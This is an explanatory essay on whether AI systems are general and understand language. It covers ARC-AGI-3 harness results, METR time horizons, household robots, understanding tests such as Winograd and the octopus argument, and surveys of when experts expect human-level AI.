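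A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its choices. Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from zero to 97.1 percent when it used a harness that researchers had built around a few of the games. Its score on another game was zero with or without the harness. The researchers' ideas worked on the games they knew about but not on others, so the foundation excludes such harnesses from its official scores.

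Memory is a harder case. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the benchmark's official harness made its model GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these two settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

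ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two set-ups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness in September 2026 and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels.

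Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol earned its score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

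The Standard result is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter result is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people playing a new game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter gives the model memory but, unlike the harness that improved Opus 4.6's results, no strategy for particular games.

Astra's results are strong evidence that a neural network can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, at least in small worlds. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Marcus had thought such rules needed built-in machinery. But outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, and the games are easier than most of life because nothing changes while the player thinks and there is always a solution.

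*ARC-AGI-3* also claims that models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge, and that human reasoning has no such limit. This overstates the difference. In a logic test by the psychologist Peter Wason, only about one person in ten chooses the right cards when the rule concerns letters and numbers. When Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule about the drinking age instead, about three-quarters got it right.

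### Long tasks and paid work

The research organisation METR measures something closer to a day's work. It times skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline, which you can write as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

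In December 2025 METR first estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, longer than any earlier model's. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, so it would succeed nine times in ten on tasks of about seven minutes. The 50 percent horizon had grown much faster than the length of task that models could complete reliably.

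METR has since run short of hard tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model solves nearly every task in the test, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

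A model with a long horizon on one kind of task can have a much shorter one on another. In July 2025, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. In another METR study that summer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use as written, because of problems such as missing documentation or poor code quality.

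The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring competence as Brooks understands it. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and video games. The average project had taken about 29 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent, or six projects. Other attempts had damaged files, missing parts or amateurish work.

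A month earlier, OpenAI had reported a far better result from a test called GDPval. Professionals from 44 occupations compared AI work with that of experienced people, without knowing which was which, and rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good or better 47.6 percent of the time. Both results can be right, because GDPval's tasks were shorter, about seven hours on average, and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. Most called for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suit a language model better than animation does.

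Both tests predate the models of 2026, so neither can measure how Astra would perform. But their results show that a claim about generality depends heavily on who chooses the tasks.

### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, described a simple test for AGI to Ford in the Packt Publishing book. He said nobody will have solved AGI until a system can enter an average American home it has never seen and "somehow figure out how to make a cup of coffee". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had suggested the same test years before.

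People make coffee with little thought, but to pass this test a robot has to find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house, open cupboards with unfamiliar latches, tell coffee from cocoa and work out whether the machine takes pods or filters. If there are no filters, it has to find another way. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot making coffee, but the robot was putting a pod into one particular machine after training on about ten hours of human demonstrations. The test was meant to exclude that kind of preparation.

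Some robots now work in places where they were not trained. In 2024 Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained networks to open doors and drawers, pick up napkins and bags, and set fallen objects upright. The robots succeeded 90 percent of the time on average in new places with new objects, when a second system checked the result and let them try again. Each of the five skills had its own network, though, so the systems were robust but very narrow.

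In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a single model that could attempt several chores, such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In three homes that weren't in the data, it could clean a kitchen or bedroom over several minutes. In a separate test, training on about 100 other places worked nearly as well as training in the test rooms. The model still made many mistakes, and the company said it was aiming for a model that could handle new surroundings, not new skills.

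Brooks had told Ford that assembling some IKEA furniture took him perhaps 200 different movements. He thought a team with his company's robots might produce a rough demonstration of one of those movements after months of work. He also argued that robots need more than better hands, because a person can do more with a cheap plastic grabber made for reaching high shelves than any robot could do with its hand.

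The person also contributes eyes, an arm and a sense of touch, so the comparison isn't quite fair to robots. It is fairer to compare a robot under remote control with the same robot working by itself. In 2024, researchers at Stanford showed that Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, could cook and do laundry while a person guided its arms. By itself, it could do only a few of these jobs, after training on each, which suggests that its hardware was capable of more housework than its networks were.

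Nobody appears to have published a proper trial of the coffee test. On the available evidence, robots work somewhat reliably in unfamiliar homes and can do a few different tasks, but they are far from being able to handle whatever they find there.

### Hinton's uneven machines

This evidence fits Hinton's forecast that networks would surpass people at some things while staying worse at others. In July 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. The same model scored only 7.8 percent on games that members of the public can work out in a few minutes.

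But the forecast was easy to satisfy, because Hinton didn't say which abilities would lag or for how long. Any uneven set of results would support it, and people's abilities are uneven too. Particular weaknesses have also tended not to last. Two months after OpenAI complained about Sol's scores, Astra had overtaken most of the people tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who praised both the model's ability in new environments and how efficiently it learned. Hinton's forecast has been right so far about housework, but it stopped being true of puzzles on a screen after about eight years.

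### A test that developers couldn't prepare for

In a more decisive test, a developer would first freeze a model's weights. An independent group would then draw a few hundred tasks at random from ordinary people's work and home lives, so that neither the developer nor the testers could favour convenient ones. The model would get the same instructions, tools and time as a capable person new to the task. Its harness could supply memory but no task-specific advice, and nobody could correct the model while it worked.

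The group would have to report how often the model did each job properly, since an average can hide jobs it never gets right. If the model matched the newcomers on nearly all the computer work, including jobs unlike any public test, it would be hard to keep calling deep learning narrow in that domain. If it did well only on jobs that resembled existing benchmarks, the critics would have been right about adaptability, even if its benchmark scores were high.

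The physical half would need robots, and a failure could come from a weak gripper as easily as from a poor network. The group could tell which was at fault by having a person operate the same robot remotely, through the same cameras. If the person could make coffee in 95 kitchens out of 100 and the network in only 20, the hardware would not explain the network's low score.

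## Do language models understand language?

By late 2026 language models can do many things that Martin Ford's interviewees thought would require real understanding. They fill in facts that a text leaves out, usually work out what a user wants, and in some cases keep an internal record of the situation a text describes. They also make mistakes you wouldn't expect from someone who understood the text. Whether they understand language depends partly on how common such mistakes are and partly on what "understand" means.

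The interviewees had already seen a machine that seemed to understand language. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and hints. Marcus had thought this was too hard for the AI of the time. He told Ford, in Packt Publishing's 2018 book, that he eventually realized Watson could win mostly by finding the right Wikipedia page, because about 95 percent of the answers are page titles. That narrows the problem but doesn't make it easy, since Watson still had to get from a pun to one title among millions.

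Grosz thought Watson's mistakes were the most interesting thing about it, because they showed where it wasn't processing language the way people do. One clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city with two airports, one named after a World War II hero and the other after a battle. The city was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

### What the interviewees meant by understanding

David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson team, told Ford about a question in his seven-year-old daughter's science book, which asked how electricity is produced. She noticed that the book had earlier used the word "created" and mentioned water flowing over turbines, so she could have copied that phrase and been right. Instead she told her father that she had no idea what electricity was. Ferrucci thought most language software worked by matching text, as she could have done, but his daughter knew that she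 didn't understand.

The interviewees wanted several different abilities from a machine that understands language, and a system could have some of them without the others:

- It should use words correctly in new cases. Marcus said deep learning could manage rough translation, which doesn't need "real comprehension", but was otherwise a poor tool for language.
- It should infer what a text leaves unsaid. Etzioni asked whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, and whether a plant in a dark room would grow faster if you moved it nearer the window.
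- It should recognise why somebody is speaking. Grosz wanted a computer to realise that a person who reports a broken printer wants it fixed.
- It should connect words to the world. Bengio wanted systems to link words to images, videos or the objects that a robot handles.
- It should build a model of what a text describes. Ferrucci wanted one that the machine could explain, discuss and correct.

Bengio also said that understanding comes in degrees. A cat understands a door, but not as well as a person does.

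### Defining a concept and applying it

Language models define most technical terms well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can also apply their definitions. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. The researchers argue that a few good answers are convincing evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrong and write wrong haikus. If a model can define a haiku correctly and still get haikus wrong, an exam designed for people may not measure what the model understands.

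"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time to write an example that met certain conditions, and failed equally often to edit one as asked. They also misclassified about 28 percent of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

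A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that many students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers should have given people the same test. Both objections are fair, and without human scores it is hard to judge how bad a 40 percent error rate is. The researchers had doubled the error rates for classification to allow for guessing. The post halves all the published error rates to undo this, but the 40 percent figures had not been doubled and shouldn't be halved. Rhyme may be an especially unfair test, since a model trained on text has no exposure to spoken words.

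Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it which it had written. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which reasons before answering. In another test, models graded their own answers to questions they had written, and reasoning didn't help. O3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about 33 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

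Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) partly checked this on newer models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping important words. Most of the five models they tested, including GPT-5.2, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. The researchers had expected models to recognise the real definitions and miss the subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway.

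Ejaz and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased towards finding fault. That is plausible, but some of the "correct" definitions are open to criticism. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, although other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too. A model could reject that definition because it has learned how people use the term.

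### Common sense and the Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense based on pronouns. It is named after Terry Winograd, who had written a famous example decades earlier: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if you change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to work out who "they" refers to.

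Levesque warned that badly chosen sentences would make the answer obvious. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant, so the solver doesn't have to think about the situation.

Programs did poorly on the test for several years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1 percent on the original 285 examples in 2018. A year later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on about 40,000 similar problems, and it scored 90.1 percent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, reports that several systems had scored above 90 percent by 2019.

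Many researchers decided that the test had been weaker than it looked. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that a program could solve about one in seven of the problems using word associations. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" removed. People write about removing trees much more often than about removing roofs, so a program can choose the tree without knowing what happened.

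That doesn't explain success on the other six-sevenths of the problems. The Allen Institute team also built a larger test, WinoGrande, and used software to filter out problems that networks could solve by association. The best network then scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent. Association had inflated the earlier scores, but models kept improving after researchers removed many of the problems it could solve.

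In the interview from Packt Publishing's book, Etzioni warned that with natural language "we don't even know, in some sense, the right questions to ask". He also said he had seen no data to suggest that common sense would emerge from statistical models, but would be very excited to see it. Some such data has since appeared. In 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was now dead. Later models correctly identify the drink as harmless, and they can answer Etzioni's questions about the elephant and the plant. Those examples have been public for years and may have been in the training data, but the models can also answer similar questions about other animals and other openings.

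Language models' common sense is still sensitive to wording. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions could change the models' scores.

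People make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the numbers. The children knew that sheep don't determine a captain's age, but they had learned to use all the numbers in school problems. The kiwi mistake may have a similar cause, in which case a model can make it even when it knows enough about fruit to answer correctly.

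### Working out what people know and want

Language models now handle indirect requests well, such as when someone says "The printer is broken" to ask for it to be fixed. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on psychologists' tests of how well a person understands what others think and want. GPT-4 recognised indirect requests at least as well as people did.

GPT-4 did worse on stories about faux pas, such as one in which a visitor criticises some curtains without knowing that her host has just bought them. It recognised that the remark would hurt, but often gave no definite answer about whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, its answers were almost perfect. So it could infer what the visitor knew, but its answers to the original question were too cautious.

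*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger weakness in newer models. In one of its stories, Mark throws a stick into some trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the trees, Rufus stops beside a badly injured person. Mark calls him, but Rufus doesn't come back. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. He will look for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person.

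People got 92 percent of these questions right without any practice. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 69 percent, and GPT-5.4 got 61 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 90 percent on an older test with stories about where objects are. Yang and colleagues point out that many older tests include direct questions about what a character believes, which prompts the model to track that belief. Their own question is about what Mark will do, so the model has to infer without such a prompt that his knowledge matters.

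Another possible explanation for the result is that models were predicting the plot instead of Mark's next decision, since in fiction a man whose dog has found a body usually finds it too. But people also know how stories go, and nearly all of them took the question as the researchers intended. The gap was smaller when the task was to spot stories in which a character acts on knowledge they couldn't have. People scored 76 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 68 percent.

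Grosz was most interested in whole conversations. In the 1970s she put an expert and an apprentice in separate rooms, had the expert explain a job, and studied their conversation. She found that its structure depended on the structure of the job. She later told researchers who were training dialogue systems on social media that exchanges on Twitter are not real dialogue.

In May 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested conversations of the kind she meant. They took instructions that models could usually follow and revealed them one piece at a time, as people often do when they haven't planned what to say. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the researchers gave a model all the pieces in one message, it did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the wording wasn't the main problem. The models tended to guess too early what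 the user wanted and then build on the wrong guess.

Reasoning models such as o3 had the same difficulty, but all 15 models predate the systems of 2026. METR's measurements show that those newer systems can stay on task through many hours of programming. But METR's tasks come with full instructions at the start, so they don't test whether a model can gradually work out what someone wants.

### The octopus argument

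In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that text alone can't teach meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

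The octopus handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult, but it can send the sort of praise that B has sent before, and A may suspect nothing. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus has never seen a similar message and can't work out an answer, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

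Bender and Koller define form as the part of language you can observe, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, because text contains only form. They compare it to a system that reads many computer programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs.

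The simplest reply is that modern chatbots give sensible advice about bears. GPT-2 wrote nonsense when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message, so the improvement counts against anyone who took the story as a forecast. But today's models have read a great deal about bears and sticks, and the octopus had not, so their advice doesn't refute the argument about meaning.

A stronger reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022. To understand "postage stamp", you need to know about letters, post offices and payment, and you could learn most of this by reading. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a related idea the same year. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid made of text characters, then tested it on related words such as "right". The largest model could often apply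 what it had learned to the related words, but smaller ones couldn't. It seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid. An octopus that had learned such relations might learn English quickly once it saw the island.

The argument is also limited to systems trained only on form, as Bender and Koller made clear. Many leading models now learn from images and sound as well, and some control robots. These models have some of the grounding that Bengio asked for, though a picture of a rope still can't teach a model how the rope feels when it slips. In 2022, language researchers were almost evenly split on whether a text-only model could understand anything in a non-trivial sense. LeCun goes further than Bender and Koller, doubting that language is central to intelligence at all.

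### Evidence from inside the networks

If a model builds an internal representation of what a text describes, researchers should be able to find it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or any picture of the board, yet its predicted moves were nearly always legal.

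The researchers then trained a second, simple network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2 percent of squares. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed its activity to what it would have been if a disc had been the other colour. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network tracked the board and used it to choose moves.

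A small game is a favourable case because the board completely determines which moves are legal. In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen reported that Othello-GPT works out the position with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a network on routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, so that some routes needed detours, its accuracy fell to 67 percent.

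Large language models show a similar mixture. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared first and then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had combined two facts, since changing the middle step wouldn't have produced the right capital for another state if the model had memorised the sentence. They also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it chose a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line.

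Their work on arithmetic is less encouraging for Ferrucci, who wanted machines to explain their reasoning. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, though, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason.

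The Anthropic team said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So these examples show that language models sometimes reason with internal representations of facts, but not how often they do.

Karvonen found that a small network trained only on records of chess games tracked the board and nearly always made legal moves. General chatbots had far more text to learn from, including the rules, but they still made illegal moves. In June 2025, Marcus cited these errors as evidence that chatbots lack proper world models, and that August he wrote that GPT-5 still had the problem. His criticism is sound for GPT-5, but GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games a year later makes it doubtful that the weakness is permanent.

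### Hinton's claim and the word "understand"

Hinton says that these models understand language. In a 2023 television interview, he argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word very well. His argument is similar to Sutskever's about the detective novel and has the same weakness, since a model can predict the next word correctly most of the time without understanding every sentence.

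Hinton's better argument is about how the models work. Like his 1980s network that learned family trees, a language model turns each word into a large set of features and adjusts them to fit the surrounding words. These features then interact to predict the features of the next word. Hinton thinks this is what understanding consists of, in people as well as machines. He often gives the made-up example "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Even if you have never seen the verb before, you can tell from the other words that she probably hit him, and so can a language model.

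Others still deny that language models understand language. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call the models "synthetic text extruding machines". LeCun continues to say the models don't understand the physical world, and Marcus says they lack reliable models of it.

Hinton and Bender disagree mainly about what "understanding" means. Bender accepts that a model's answers can be fluent and useful, but she thinks understanding requires a link between words and something outside language, which a text-only system lacks. Hinton thinks the right features interacting in the right way are enough. No test of a model's answers could settle their disagreement, because a text-only model that never made a mistake would still not understand by Bender's definition.

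Marcus and Hinton both expect a machine that understands to have an internal model of what it is talking about, but they disagree about how good the existing ones are. Researchers could test this by giving a language model a long description of an imaginary town with its own laws, then asking about it in many different wordings over several days. If the answers were consistent, and changing the network's internal representation of one law changed every answer that depended on it, Marcus would have good reason to reconsider. If the change affected only some of those answers, Hinton would have to explain why a collection of separate habits deserves to be called understanding. His case would also be weaker if the models of 2026 still failed to apply 40 percent of the concepts they can define, while people rarely failed to apply the concepts they can define.

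The octopus thought experiment suggests a test that Bender might find relevant. Researchers could train a large model only on text and then connect it to a camera. If the model needed thousands of labelled pictures to match its words to objects, it would have learned little from text about what those words refer to. If it could name most of what it saw after a few examples, the text must have contained much more information about the world than her argument allows.

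Grosz would prefer to judge a machine by how it works with people. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2012 she proposed a replacement, in which the machine would have to be such a good teammate over a long period that its colleagues never had to wonder why it had made a mistake no person would make.

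## When researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI

Leading researchers' estimates of when AI will match people differ by more than 150 years. They disagree about how fast the technology will improve, but they have also answered different questions, because "human-level" can mean anything from holding a two-hour conversation to doing every job in the economy. Most surveys report a 50% year, the year by which a person or group thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. A 50% year of 2050 therefore leaves a 50% chance that the event will happen after 2050 or never.

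### Ford's 18 guesses

Ford asked all 23 of his interviewees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 18 gave one. Their guesses, published by Packt in 2018, were 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest and Brooks the latest.

The mean guess is 2099, 81 years after 2018, and the median is 2093. Leaving out Brooks's guess of 2200 lowers the mean only to 2093, so that one guess doesn't explain the late average. Four people guessed 2040 or earlier, and the other 14 guessed 2068 or later.

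These dates look more precise than they are. Eight of them are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after 2018, which suggests that people picked a round number instead of calculating a date. Five more are some other multiple of ten years after 2018. Of the remaining dates, 2040, 2080 and 2200 are round years, and only 2029 and 2036 fit neither pattern.

Answers from the five people who declined could also have moved the median a long way. If all five expected human-level AI after 2118, the median for the whole group would be 2118. If they all expected it before 2068, the median would be 2068.

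Bengio refused to name a year in his interview. He compared AI research to climbing a hill and seeing more hills behind it. Hinton told Ford that a machine would probably pass a two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years. In May 2023 he shortened his forecast for general-purpose AI to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence". Kurzweil had a similar test in mind when he predicted 2029. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules that gave each judge two hours with it.

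### Surveys and forecasts since 2012

Ford thought his group was pessimistic, because most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. In one of those surveys, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The 170 people who replied gave a median of 2040 for the year by which this would be 50% likely. Among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, who were one of the groups, the 29 who replied gave a median of 2050.

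AI Impacts has used a stricter definition of human-level AI in the surveys it began in 2016. It asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, don't count. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions are identical to those of 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the years can reasonably be compared.

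In September 2026 AI Impacts released a fourth set of results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts received replies from about 10 percent of the 19,874 addresses. It adds that the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, whose staff now publish less at these conferences.

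The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did.

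Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus. For its question about the first general AI system, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems. In July 2026, the combined forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032.

In the newest poll, which is also one of the smallest, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, as the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Twenty-two percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years, so the median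 answer was three to five years. Fifty-two percent also said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it would exist within five years.

The well-known forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but his median was 2028, meaning he saw a 50% chance of it happening by then. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast spreads some probability over many later years.

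| Source | Date of answers | Who answered | What has to happen | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 experts | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 researchers | Machines can do all tasks / all occupations better and more cheaply | 2061 / 2136 |
| Ford | 2018 | 18 interviewees | "Human-level AI", with no fixed definition | 2093 |
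| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Same as 2016 | 2042 / 2098 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts / superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 / 2047, if before 2100 |
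| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes four tests | 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait until machines could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The drop between 2016 and 2022 mostly reflects the six years that had passed, since the expected date moved only one year earlier. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also added four publication venues to its original two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar views.

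### How AI Impacts turns thousands of answers into one year

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Half of them estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that, for example, machines will be able to do every task. The other half estimate the chance of this happening within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A computer then fits a smooth curve, known as a gamma distribution, as closely as possible to each person's three points.

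The next step is to average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives for year t, and there are n people, the group's probability is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

and the group's 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Suppose three researchers' curves give probabilities of 95, 45 and 10 percent for 2045. The average is 50 percent, so the group's 50% year is 2045, even though two of the three think the event will probably come later.

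AI Impacts does not average the years people named, because a few extreme answers would distort the result. In 2023, the median respondent expected to wait 70 years for a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

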